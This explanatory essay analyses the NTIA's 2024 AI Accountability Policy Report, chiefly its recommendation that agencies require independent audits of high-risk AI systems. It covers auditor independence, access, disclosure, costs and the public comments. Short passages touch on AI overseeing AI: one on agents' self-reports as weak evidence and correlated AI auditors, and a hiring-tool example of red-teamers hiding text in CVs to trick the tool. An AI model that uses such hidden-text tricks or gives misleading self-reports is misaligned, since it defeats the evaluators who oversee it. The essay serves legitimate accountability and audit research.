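# Independent audits and independent evaluations in the NTIA's 2024 AI Accountability Policy Report

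## Where the report came from and what it recommended

Ellen P. Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024) recommends ways for the US federal government to hold the companies that build and use AI systems accountable for the risks those systems create. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published it on 27 March 2024 and credited Goodman as principal author, alongside its own staff. The sixth of its eight recommendations, on audits, is that federal agencies should require outsiders to evaluate high-risk AI systems where needed. How much this recommendation demands depends on a few qualifying words, some of which the NTIA dropped when it publicised the report.

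### An agency that advises

An executive order created the NTIA in 1978, and Congress later wrote its functions into law, according to the agency's profile of itself, *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration*. In the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *47 USC 901*, Congress named it the executive agency "principally responsible for advising the President" on telecommunications and information policy. Most of its work concerns broadband access and radio spectrum. It has no power to send an auditor into an AI company or keep an AI product off the market.

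Some other agencies have such powers in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, has obtained orders requiring third-party audits of companies after lapses in data security or privacy. The NTIA could only urge such agencies, and Congress, to do more. In the fact sheet it issued with the report, the NTIA (2024) said it would "work with other parts of government to support" the recommendations.

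### From the request for comment to publication

Alan Davidson (2024) said in *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability*, a speech at Yale Law School on the day the report came out, that the work had begun more than 18 months earlier, before ChatGPT was a household name. Davidson was then an assistant secretary of commerce and head of the NTIA.

The public stage began on 13 April 2023, when the NTIA published a request for comment in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's daily journal of official notices. The NTIA invited anyone to answer its 34 questions. It wanted to know which evaluations companies should carry out before and after they deploy an AI system, what evaluators would need to vouch for a system, whether government should require audits or licences, and what could be learned from other industries. The NTIA (2023) said in the request that it would draw on the answers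 to write a report. It received more than 1,440 comments.

In July and September 2023, while the NTIA was preparing its report, the White House secured voluntary commitments from leading AI developers, including a promise to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find flaws). On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which required developers of certain highly capable models to make disclosures to the government. It also gave testing and evaluation tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

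The NTIA's request for comment came six months before that order, so the order did not prompt the report. When Davidson listed what the order had asked of the NTIA, he named a different study, on AI models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are widely available. Goodman still called the recommendations a "natural follow-on" to the order and borrowed its definition of red-teaming. Goodman also counted NIST's tasks under the order towards the first recommendation, so part of the programme depended on work that a later president could cancel.

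### The accountability chain

The recommendations rest on a model that Goodman drew as a chain. Information about an AI system supports independent evaluation of it, and the evaluation informs the consequences that courts, regulators and buyers impose on the company responsible. Goodman called information and evaluation "accountability inputs".

The developer of a hiring tool, for example, knows what data went into it, but the employer who buys it usually does not. The employer therefore cannot tell whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. The developer, in turn, may never learn how the tool behaves once an employer has adapted it. This is why the first link consists of documentation, disclosure and access. Companies disclose some information themselves, for instance in model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model's uses, performance and limits.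 Outsiders get the rest through access to data, code or the model itself, subject to protections for privacy, security and trade secrets.

At the second link, an independent evaluator uses this material. The evaluator might check the developer's claim that the tool is accurate, or test whether the tool discriminates unlawfully, regardless of what the developer has claimed.

Then something has to happen as a result, and there are three routes.

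- **Liability.** A rejected applicant may not even know that software made the decision. An evaluation can supply the evidence for a lawsuit.
- **Regulation.** An agency can act on what evaluators find. The FTC has already pursued companies over deceptive claims about their algorithms, and in some cases has forced them to destroy algorithms that they developed with unlawfully obtained data.
- **Markets.** Employers can prefer a tool that has passed. Goodman's model here was Energy Star, the US government label for energy-efficient appliances, which companies seek voluntarily.

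"Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable," Goodman wrote, and by the same logic an audit that nobody acts on doesn't either. A law that requires developers to publish documents provides only disclosure, the first link in the accountability chain. The NTIA worked out the last link, consequences, in the least detail. Goodman treated who should pay for harm from AI as largely outside the report's scope and left it to courts, agencies and legislatures.

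### The eight recommendations

The NTIA sorted its recommendations into guidance, support and regulatory requirements. It said policymakers should feel free to consider them independently, so a government could adopt one without the rest.

Three of the recommendations fall under guidance. The first is for agencies to work with stakeholders on guidelines for AI audits and auditors, covering how to design an audit, what it should examine and how to certify auditors. The second concerns standard disclosures, which give auditors a starting point. The third is for agencies to help clarify liability. Goodman noted that independent evaluation may depend on exposing some people, perhaps auditors, to lawsuits and shielding others, perhaps researchers.

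The fourth and fifth recommendations fall under Support. The fourth covers people and tools: test datasets, computing power, access to systems, training for a workforce of evaluators, and prizes and bounties for red-teaming. The fifth covers research into testing methods and into tools that let evaluators examine a system without exposing private data or sensitive parts of the model. Goodman saw the US AI Safety Institute, then a new body at NIST, as an important step in this direction. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

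The regulatory group begins with the sixth recommendation, on audits and other independent evaluations. The seventh is for cross-sector capacity, such as national registries of high-risk deployments, harmful incidents and audits. The eighth would require government suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance and assurance practices. This is weaker than mandating audits through procurement, because the NTIA's stated aim was for these firms to have sound *internal* assurances, which a company could have without an outside auditor.

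Only the sixth and eighth recommendations have the word "require" in their main sentence. Of the two, only the sixth covers independent scrutiny of AI systems in the wider economy.

### What recommendation 6 asks for

The NTIA advised federal agencies to use "existing and/or new authorities" to make companies submit, where needed, to evaluation by outsiders and inspection by regulators. The advice covers "high-risk AI model classes and systems", meaning those that pose a high risk of harming people's rights or safety in the setting where they are used.

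The recommendation includes the phrase about authorities because some agencies can already set risk categories and demand independent evaluations, while others would need new powers. It therefore doesn't create a single national audit rule, but leaves each agency to act within its own field and legal powers. Agencies may also have to require documentation and disclosure first, so that evaluators have the information they need.

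The strength of the demand varies from one passage to another, and it varies again in the NTIA's publicity.

| Where the wording appears | What it says about audits and evaluations |
|---|---|
| Recommendation 6, main sentence | Agencies should "require as needed independent evaluations and regulatory inspections" |
| Recommendation 6, explanation in the summary | High-risk systems "should in some circumstances be subject to mandatory independent evaluation and/or certification" |
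| Recommendation 6, full discussion | Government should work towards audit requirements "in some situations"; these "may need delayed implementation" |
| Earlier chapter on evaluations | Audits should "be required, regulatory authority permitting, for designated high-risk AI systems" |
| NTIA fact sheet | "Federal agencies should require independent audits and regulatory inspections" of high-risk models and systems |
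| Davidson at Yale | Government "ought to require independent audits of the highest-risk AI systems" |

The fact sheet drops "as needed" from the main sentence, which makes the demand sound unconditional. It also replaces "evaluations" with "audits", which narrows what an agency could choose from. An audit is one kind of independent evaluation, which an outsider carries out against transparent criteria. These edits were hardly a late change of policy, since the web edition of the summary, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), carries the same date as the fact sheet and keeps both "as needed" and "in some circumstances".

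Davidson's version is firmer than the report but narrower. It covers only the "highest-risk" systems, such as those with direct effects on physical safety or health, whereas the report gives harm to people's rights the same weight as harm to their safety. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*, Davidson did warn reporters that a well-functioning audit system could take years to build and would need a workforce of AI auditors. Davidson added that existing regulators, including the FDA and the FTC, could build audits into their own work, and that some recommendations needed no new law.

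The full text of recommendation 6 is the best measure of what the NTIA called for, and the fact sheet is best read as shorthand for it. In that recommendation, Goodman found "strong arguments" for mandatory audits of high-risk systems, but acknowledged that requiring them for all such systems might not yet be feasible because AI auditing was still immature. A reader could fairly quote the report's firmest line, in the chapter on evaluations, as proof that the NTIA wanted mandatory audits, but Goodman introduced that line with the words "We recommend below", which refer to recommendation 6 and its qualifications.

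The report is even less settled on scrutiny before release. In the summary, the NTIA wrote that evaluation or certification should be mandatory for some models and systems, both before release and on an ongoing basis. (Certification is a statement by an independent body that a system has met criteria set in advance.) In the full discussion, Goodman asked only for "additional consideration" of whether certain high-risk systems need certification, or proof of the developer's claims, before release. The two passages are not quite consistent, and an audit law with no certification step before release could still satisfy the more cautious one.

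Regulatory inspections are easy to overlook because most of the publicity was about audits. An inspection is an examination by a government agency, and the main sentence lists it alongside independent evaluation. Goodman added that audits are valuable but do not make inspection less important. A scheme that relies only on private auditors would leave out one of the two measures in that sentence.

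Red-teaming has a smaller role in the report than its prominence in AI policy might suggest. Recommendation 6 does not mention it. In the summary, Goodman listed it with audits and performance evaluations as a form of independent evaluation, and under the fourth recommendation, the government would fund it. An agency could require red-teaming by outsiders if it decided that was the right evaluation for a particular system, but the NTIA did not ask for it as a separate duty on every high-risk system. A developer that red-teams its own model is doing a self-assessment, which recommendation 6 does not count as independent.

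## How to tell an independent audit from other evaluations

People in AI policy often use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" as synonyms. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warns that such terms "risk losing their meaning" unless people are clear about the purpose of each exercise.

Goodman mostly kept the terms distinct. Using the report's glossary and its chapters on evaluation, a reader can ask four questions about any document that a company offers as proof of scrutiny: who did the work, what criteria they used, what access they had, and what they disclosed. It makes sense to ask them in that order, because a test by a company's own staff is a self-assessment however good its criteria.

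The NTIA's glossary of terms defines an audit as "an evaluation of performance and/or process against transparent criteria". In its earlier request for comment, the NTIA had said that a company might audit itself, hire a contractor (a "second party") to do it, or submit to an audit by a third party. In the report, Goodman used "audit" only for independent evaluations.

| Evaluation | Who does it | What they do | Is it independent? |
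|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An outsider | Judges a system's performance, or the processes behind it, against transparent criteria | Yes, by definition |
| Self-assessment | The developer or deployer | Examines its own system, for instance in an impact or risk assessment | No |
| Conformity assessment | Anyone; the definition names no assessor | Shows that a product, process or organisation fulfils specified requirements | Only if an outsider does it |
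| Red-teaming | Outsiders or the developer's own team | Attacks the system to find flaws | Only if outsiders do it |
| Certification | An independent body | States that a system has met criteria set in advance | Yes; it requires an independent evaluation first |
| Licensing | A government, or a certifier whose approval the law requires | Makes certification a condition of release | Yes, for the same reason |
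| Regulatory inspection | A government agency | Examines a system and its effects | A separate category, alongside independent evaluation |

Conformity assessment is the easiest of these to confuse with an audit. An assessor checks specified requirements, while an auditor may also have to judge matters that no requirement covers yet, such as whether a company has reduced a risk enough. Goodman therefore called audit the broader term.

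### Who did the work

Goodman used "independent evaluation" to mean an evaluation by an external third party. Goodman still saw a role for self-assessment. A company's staff can see material that outsiders can't, their methods were more mature than outsiders' in 2024, and auditors often start by checking the staff's findings. But staff may be more forgiving of their employer's product, and companies often keep the results private. Goodman didn't think forcing companies to publish would be an easy fix, since pressure to disclose may make self-assessments less rigorous.

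The report gives conflicting evidence on whether an outside firm counts as independent when the company chooses and pays it. The definition of independent evaluation includes the words "third-party", and the request for comment had put contracted auditors in a separate, second-party class. On a strict reading, a consultant whom the vendor pays is therefore not independent. Elsewhere, though, Goodman assumed that companies would hire their auditors, and treated capture by the client as a danger to manage. Goodman also looked to financial auditing as a model, where companies pay their auditors. The report as a whole better fits a looser reading, in which payment doesn't disqualify an auditor but something else has to protect the auditor's judgement.

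Two laws set rules for auditor independence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, defines independence for those who audit public companies' accounts. Some commenters wanted to apply its definition to AI audits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines by independent organisations with no conflicts of interest. Whether an auditor qualifies depends partly on which other services it has sold to the platform in the previous 12 months.

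Goodman thought it fairly uncontroversial to measure independence by a prescribed professional standard, but didn't pick one. Goodman also passed on a warning that auditors can satisfy formal rules and still be captive to whoever pays them. An auditor who met the European test would have a good claim to independence in the NTIA's sense, but a consultant who had helped build the same system a few months earlier would not.

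Red-teaming alongside the developer raises a similar problem. The glossary definition covers testing "in collaboration with developers of AI", but in the body of the report Goodman described red-teaming as the practice of outside researchers. Collaboration can't disqualify a test, because Goodman expected that evaluators would often need a company's cooperation to examine a system fully. A better criterion is who carries out the attacks and who controls the findings. The evaluation is independent if outsiders attack a model that the developer's engineers help them run, but it is close to a self-assessment if those engineers choose the attacks or edit the results.

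Even an independent red-team exercise is usually not an audit. Red-teamers look for flaws, often without a fixed standard to test against, so finding no flaws does not show that the system met a standard.

### Against what criteria

An audit can have either of two scopes. In claim validation, the auditor checks whether the system performs as its developer or deployer says, within stated limits. For example, if a vendor advertises that its software transcribes speech with 95% accuracy on clear recordings, the auditor measures the accuracy to see whether the claim is true. Because the vendor chose the measure, there is little to dispute, and consumer protection law already provides remedies for false commercial claims. ForHumanity, a non-profit that provides AI audit services, gave the NTIA another reason to prefer yes-or-no questions: auditors may one day be liable for false assurance, as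 financial auditors are.

The drawback of auditing only a developer's claims is that a developer who claims little has little to prove. A wider audit applies criteria for trustworthy AI regardless of what the developer has claimed. NIST's criteria include validity and reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. Such an audit may still test only for unlawful discrimination, or it may cover governance, technical design and every risk the developer has identified.

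Findings are harder to reduce to yes or no here because somebody has to set a threshold. One advocacy group told the NTIA that a standard for bias audits may have to state how far a system's performance can vary by race or gender before the system counts as biased. Technical standards bodies hesitate to set such limits. They may publish ways to measure a risk without saying how much is acceptable, so a company can fully comply with a standard while its system remains unacceptably risky.

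For an audit, Goodman listed five elements and said that they were not exhaustive:

- Claim substantiation: whether the system is fit for its purpose where people will use it, and whether its performance, processes and controls are as claimed.
- Acceptable risk: whether the company has reduced the risks to everyone affected far enough, in the view of independent evaluators or by suitable benchmarks.
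- Data quality: whether the data behind the system has a sound origin, is relevant and broad enough, and comes under proper governance.
- Process controls: whether the company consulted workers, consumers and communities, monitors the system, and fixes new risks. It should also have an internal reviewer with real power who was not directly involved in building or running the system.
- Communication: whether the documentation lets an evaluator answer the questions above, whether the company has told people plainly what the system does and where it fails, and whether they can question its outputs. The company should also contribute to a database of harmful incidents.

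An audit limited to claim validation needs only the first element. That element goes slightly beyond the vendor's own claims, because Goodman included fitness for the system's "likely, or actual" setting as well as its intended one. An accurate and fair system could still do badly in the fuller audit if nobody monitors it or if its maker kept no records.

The report is inconsistent about whether claim validation is enough to count as an audit. It is enough under the glossary's definition, but in the discussion of the first recommendation, on guidelines for auditors, Goodman wanted audits to apply substantive criteria "regardless of claims made", and wanted a broad range of stakeholders to help develop those criteria. A law that required only claim validation would require audits in the glossary's sense but fall short of the guidelines Goodman had in mind.

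### With what access

How much an evaluator needs to see depends on what they are trying to find out. Access to a system's inputs and outputs, known as black-box access, may be enough to test whether the system discriminates unlawfully. But to judge training data or internal controls, the evaluator needs to see documents, data, perhaps code, and how the company makes decisions about design, release and changes.

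Deliberate misuse of an advanced model is the most demanding case. ARC, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, argued in its comment that auditors should be able to simulate the position of someone who had stolen the model's architecture and parameters. It suggested as a precedent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city.

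Giving evaluators access carries risks. A company might sue researchers for breaking its terms of service, outsiders might leak trade secrets or reveal how to get round safeguards, and a test for bias in lending might expose loan applicants' personal data. Goodman discussed a remedy for each. Legal safe harbours could protect researchers who act in good faith. Companies could vet evaluators and let them query a model through a controlled interface, without giving them a copy. Privacy tools could let evaluators get answers from a dataset without seeing its records.

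Commenters named lack of access as one of the main barriers to accountability, and Goodman wanted government to help work out the levels of access and the safeguards. The report sets no minimum level of access, so an outsider with black-box access can carry out an audit in the NTIA's sense if inputs and outputs are enough to answer the audit's question.

### What the evaluator disclosed

An audit by definition uses transparent criteria, so an outsider who applies undisclosed ones has done an evaluation but not an audit. Goodman also wanted auditors to disclose their scope, their methods and the standard by which they consider themselves independent. Such disclosure matters most where no consensus standard exists. The accounting firm PwC pointed out that without an accepted body of standards, readers can't tell from the word "audit" alone how much work the auditor did, how much assurance the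 findings offer, or what the auditor's qualifications are.

An audit can be independent without being published in full. The proposed national registry of audits would hold only *disclosable* ones, and Goodman accepted that registries have to balance openness against the danger of showing attackers where a system is weak. But Goodman also warned about nondisclosure agreements that stop red-teamers from sharing what they find, because regulators, courts and buyers can't act on findings they never see. It helps to check whether an agreement covers the findings themselves, which usually rules out a useful public report, or only source code, which doesn't.

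### Auditing the auditors

Goodman devoted several pages to how finance had already solved much of this. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the rules for company accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, recognises those rules as generally accepted. Managers certify that their figures and financial controls are sound, and an independent professional checks their claims against the rules.

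Congress created another non-profit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), through Sarbanes-Oxley to oversee the auditors. The board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can punish firms. The SEC approves its rules and budget. Goodman judged the arrangement "relatively effective", though not beyond criticism.

A financial audit is therefore a form of claim validation in which public rules govern how managers make their claims. AI auditors had no equivalent rules in 2024. They also had no established licence, although standards organisations were beginning to draft requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. The accountants' professional body wanted AI auditors to have licences, ethical standards and independent quality control. ForHumanity wanted certified auditors to answer for false assurances, which would give them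 a financial reason to resist pressure from clients.

Goodman favoured certifying auditors but thought that requiring credentials would shrink the already small pool of people who combine technical skill with strict independence. Looser rules would produce more auditors but perhaps worse audits. Goodman suggested that openness about methods and goals might be the most important check on quality, whether or not auditors have credentials.

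The report also raises the idea of AI audit oversight boards, similar to the PCAOB, that would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Goodman drew this idea from the public comments as a feature for "possible adoption", and it is not among the report's eight recommendations. Goodman did say that the federal government should be able to conduct evaluations itself and step in when private auditors fall short.

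### Two stricter accounts from 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) later specified independence more exactly for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Claim validation alone doesn't meet this definition, and neither does any evaluation by an outsider with only public access, though both would meet the NTIA's.

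They also wanted auditors to examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. To protect independence, they proposed that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people moving between audit firms and AI companies observe a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The researchers did not rule out letting the audited company pay for the audit, but they called for urgent work on alternatives.

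Brundage and colleagues sorted audits into four assurance levels, based on how much confidence they justify. They described level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the starting point for frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out deception by the company on any matter of substance. Brundage and colleagues also revived the PCAOB idea, proposing a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would need final government approval for its standards.

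Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, objected to treating independence as a yes-or-no matter. Their subject was agentic AI, meaning systems that plan, use software tools and act with little supervision. Auditors now use such agents themselves, so an AI system may be auditing another AI system. They graded an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

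- Principal: who controls the auditor. The scale runs from self-review, through a second team in the same reporting line and then an outside organisation that the audited company pays, to one that somebody else appoints and pays and that has enforceable rights of access.
- Substrate: how far an AI auditor shares its underlying model, tools and safeguards with the system under audit.
- Evidence: who could have altered the records without anyone noticing. An agent's own account of its actions ranks lowest, and logs that its provider controls rank only one step higher.

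An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, so a fully independent auditor who relies on the provider's logs still gets a 1.

The mathematics behind the substrate scale is simple. Suppose that the system and its AI auditor each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and that their misses have correlation *ρ*. The chance that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.2, that chance is 4% when their misses are uncorrelated and 20% when they are perfectly correlated, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Extra auditors of the same kind don't help much either. A panel of *n* auditors is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two.

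Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled a conventional internal audit of an agent, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs. The modelled audit found 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen. That figure depends on values they assumed, so it illustrates the problem rather than measuring it. They were also clear that a high grade can't make up for auditors asking the wrong questions.

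Their principal scale is the most useful part for a reader of the NTIA report because it treats the independence of paid auditors as a matter of degree. An auditor the company pays ranks above an internal team but below an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays.

### An illustration: a hiring tool with four documents

In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants. An agency asks the vendor for an independent evaluation, and the vendor sends four documents.

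The first is an internal bias test, in which the vendor's own data scientists compared scores for men and women in old application files. This is a self-assessment, and better methods would not make it independent. The applicants in the old files may also differ from the people who apply to a particular employer. An auditor could still use the test as a starting point.

The next case is a report from a consultant, chosen and paid by the vendor, who confirmed the vendor's claim that the tool shortlists men and women at nearly equal rates. This is claim validation by an outsider, and on the looser reading it can count as an audit if the report states the criteria and method. The agency would also need to know what other work the consultant has done for the vendor. The report could not reach the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's principal scale. They thought that a classifier which only scores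 applications for a human to decide on needs no more than a conventional audit, so the rest of their protocol hardly applies. The bigger gap is that the consultant didn't test for differences by race, age or disability, because the vendor made no claim about them.

The red-team report comes from outside specialists who tried to trick the tool, for example by hiding text in CVs. Their work is an independent evaluation but not an audit, because they had no set criteria for the tool to meet. They also signed a nondisclosure agreement. If the agreement covers only the vendor's code, they can explain their findings to the agency and to employers. If it covers the findings, the agency needs the vendor's permission to see the full results, and employers may never learn of them.

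The last document is a certificate that the vendor's system for managing AI meets an international standard. An independent body issued it after assessing how the company is run, but did not test the ranking tool. The certificate comes from a conformity assessment of an organisation, whereas certification in the NTIA's sense is a statement about an AI system. The assessment might qualify as an audit of process, since the glossary definition covers process as well as performance. It is fair evidence on process controls, but it doesn't show an employer whether the tool treats applicants fairly.

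To close the gaps, the agency could ask for an auditor with no recent business with the vendor to rerun the bias test on an employer's real applicants, extend it to race, age and disability, examine the training data, and publish the criteria and method.

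## Deciding which systems must be audited, and when

An agency that wants to require audits has to decide which systems to cover, whether the audit comes before or after release, and when the duty begins. It also has to justify the expense and stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Recommendation 6 leaves most of this to the agencies. Goodman's reasons for the recommendation draw on arguments that companies, unions, campaigners and researchers sent to the NTIA in 2023.

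### The comments

Goodman counted about 1,250 comments from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from institutions, out of more than 1,440. Industry submitted 48% of the institutional comments, advocacy groups 37%, and academic and other research bodies 15%. A few comments came from public officials. An NTIA employee read every comment.

The most common complaint from individuals, raised by about 47% of them (nearly 590 people), was that developers were training generative AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. This complaint had little to do with audits, and Goodman largely left it to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office.

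Goodman counted some opinions, finding, for example, that more than 90% of the organisations mentioned privacy and data protection. But on whether audits should be mandatory, Goodman wrote only that "many" commenters insisted on mandatory measures, that "others" thought voluntary commitments were enough, and that plenty took positions in between.

A tally would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the commenters selected themselves. The letter from Business Roundtable (2023) represents more than 200 chief executives, while most of the other comments represent one person. The record is good evidence of which arguments were made and by whom, but not of how common a view was among the public, or even within the AI industry.

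### Which systems count as high-risk

Commenters generally agreed that riskier systems should carry heavier duties. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which opposed mandatory audits, favoured "risk-based models" and filling gaps in existing law. But commenters disagreed about how to recognise a risky system.

One way to decide which AI systems must be audited is by what people use them for. A trade association for securities firms wanted audits to focus on uses such as hiring, lending, insurance underwriting and college admissions. The other way is by how capable the underlying model is, whatever its use. Anthropic, which develops AI models, suggested that developers confidentially tell regulators about large training runs.

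These approaches pick out different systems. A simple formula that decides who gets a loan is high-risk because of its use, even though it isn't advanced. A powerful general-purpose model may have no particular use until somebody builds a product on it. The choice of approach also affects who is responsible for the system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on the operators who deploy algorithms, because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. Other commenters pointed out that developers make critical choices earlier and know things that operators don't, and Goodman held both responsible.

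For the NTIA, whether a system is "high-risk" depends mainly on how it is used. Goodman thought it difficult to label a system high-risk without knowing where someone will deploy it, and turned to November 2023 draft guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run. The draft listed categories of AI that agencies should presume to be "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", and therefore high-risk, unless the context exempts them. Goodman called this a promising way to sort AI systems generally.

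A law that lists sensitive uses and allows exemptions is therefore close to what the NTIA had in mind. A law that covers only the most capable models fits less well, because a capability threshold alone would not cover the loan formula. Recommendation 6 does mention "model classes", though, and Goodman wanted government to build the capacity to regulate foundation models, which are general models that people adapt to many tasks.

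### Mandatory or voluntary

The commenters' positions ran from compulsory outside audits to no compulsion at all. Goodman quoted or summarised these:

| Position | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Require independent audits | The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions; GovAI, a research organisation, for foundation models before and after deployment |
| Require adversarial testing before release, through NIST or researchers | Anthropic |
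| Require companies to disclose outside assurance, or say that there has been none | PwC |
| Require internal impact assessments of developers and deployers | BSA, a software trade association |
| Do not require outside audits yet | TechNet, a technology trade association |
| Rely on voluntary measures | Business Roundtable; U.S. Chamber of Commerce |

One supporter of mandatory audits said that companies have few reasons to hire outside auditors unless the law or their clients demand it. Another thought that market pressure, if it has any effect, probably favours lax audits. The AFL-CIO added that a certificate often shows only that a developer followed guidelines that it or its industry wrote.

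The opponents objected for different reasons. The HR Policy Association, which represents personnel executives, feared that compulsory audits of hiring tools would be burdensome, deepen mistrust of them and infringe intellectual property. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, preferred market-based measures, such as audits and certificates that companies offer voluntarily to win customers.

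BSA's compromise would require companies to assess their own risky systems, but BSA opposed forcing them to publish the results. A law on this model would fall short of recommendation 6. Anthropic's proposal comes closer because testing by NIST or by outside researchers is independent, even if it isn't an audit.

Goodman advised that federal policy should "not lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices", but acknowledged the case against imposing audits regardless of risk and tied the requirements to risk.

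### Before release or after

Some of the strongest calls for checks before release came from companies that would be subject to them. OpenAI supported licences for future foundation models more capable than any that developers had already shown to be safe. Microsoft's licensing proposal included advance notice of large training runs, testing by internal and external experts, and several checkpoints. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted developers of powerful systems to obtain certification of their information security, safety culture and technical safety before release.

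Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, replied that mandatory certification would create a "regulatory moat" around companies that already dominate the market. The International Center for Law & Economics warned that licensing could delay even corrections to products already in use. Trail of Bits, a security firm, thought a general licensing scheme would delay ordinary software because definitions of AI were so broad.

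The objection that licensing would shield large companies from competition applies mostly to broad schemes, though it is fair to be suspicious when those companies ask for it. Under the scheme OpenAI described, a start-up would need a licence to train a rival to OpenAI's best model, but not to build a scheduling app on someone else's model.

Goodman took the competition problem seriously and thought it impractical to certify every AI system before release. Goodman was also unenthusiastic about the usual reason for licensing foundation models, describing licensing as a response to "alleged catastrophic risks". Yet Goodman agreed with campaigners that companies should have to prove that their systems work as claimed and deserve trust. Goodman also saw an advantage in the friction that checks before release would add, because it could give accountability measures time to catch up.

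One existing model was the FDA's system for medical devices, which sorts them into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices can go on sale without review. The makers of most Class II devices must notify the FDA first, and the makers of most Class III devices need its approval. One group of researchers proposed similar tiers for AI, with the strictest requirements for the riskiest products.

Goodman suggested that the notification step could suit AI systems of limited risk, which would extend government review below the high-risk tier that recommendation 6 covers. But Goodman conceded that this step might slow or discourage development, and did not make it a recommendation.

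The FDA continues to regulate medical devices after they go on sale, and it keeps a database of harmful incidents. Commenters wanted AI oversight to continue after release too. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the NTIA that an audit before deployment may not show how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting. Another commenter wanted a new audit after every major update.

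### Now or later

TechNet objected that a mandate would be premature. Databricks, a data and AI company, agreed that the audit ecosystem was too immature to support one. The HR Policy Association said that there were no mature, agreed standards yet for testing whether a hiring system is fair, and international standards usually take about three years to write.

Qualified people were also scarce. GovAI, which favoured mandatory audits, said that only a few individuals and organisations could audit the most advanced models. Anthropic noted that most people skilled in red-teaming worked at private AI laboratories.

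Audit tools were not ready either. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a survey of audit software from the month before the NTIA's report, found many tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but they often did too little to help auditors hold anyone accountable.

Goodman accepted much of this but replied that "forcing functions" would speed up the ecosystem's growth, because if the law creates demand for audits, people will train as auditors and standards bodies will have a reason to hurry. An agency could adopt a requirement immediately and delay its effective date, which would partly address TechNet's objection to the timing.

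The report's best evidence for the forcing argument comes from audits of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. Goodman observed that these had developed rapidly and become more standardised as investors and others demanded clarity and governments required or encouraged better reporting. But the same chapter includes a warning from academics that ESG certificates risk becoming "cheap talk" because it is unclear what the auditors are auditing, which suggests that demand can increase the number of audits without ensuring their quality.

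Goodman also didn't specify a date or a test of readiness, so an agency could postpone its requirement indefinitely and still claim to follow the recommendation.

It is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Even so, CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

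### What audits cost

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", which Goodman cited in a footnote. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, said the money goes to technical, legal and social expertise, data preparation and labelling, and computing power. The Certification Working Group, which supported mandates, countered that audits cost little compared with developing a system.

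The same audit can be a minor expense for one developer and a major one for another. Suppose an audit costs $300,000. That would add 0.3% to the cost of a model that a developer spent $100 million on, but 15% to the cost of a hiring tool that a small firm spent $2 million on. Because the NTIA defined high risk mainly by how a system is used, its approach would cover many of these small firms.

Goodman thought that the costs were manageable and collected four suggestions for reducing them:

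- A standards board for risk assessment could develop modular rules, so that different bodies don't each pay to write their own.
- Auditors could query a company's data through privacy tools.
- Audits could build on the internal checks that companies already have to make.
- Trade associations or government could help companies comply.

Goodman attached no estimate of savings to any of these, so they don't rebut the Chamber's figure.

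ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), published the same day as the NTIA report, raised the cost argument again. In it, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation said that US policy should encourage businesses to hire AI developers, integrators and engineers, and not divert the money to "more auditors and lawyers". Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. That is an advantage when standards take three years, but voluntary frameworks don't bind the companies that ignore them, and supporters of mandates worried most about those companies.

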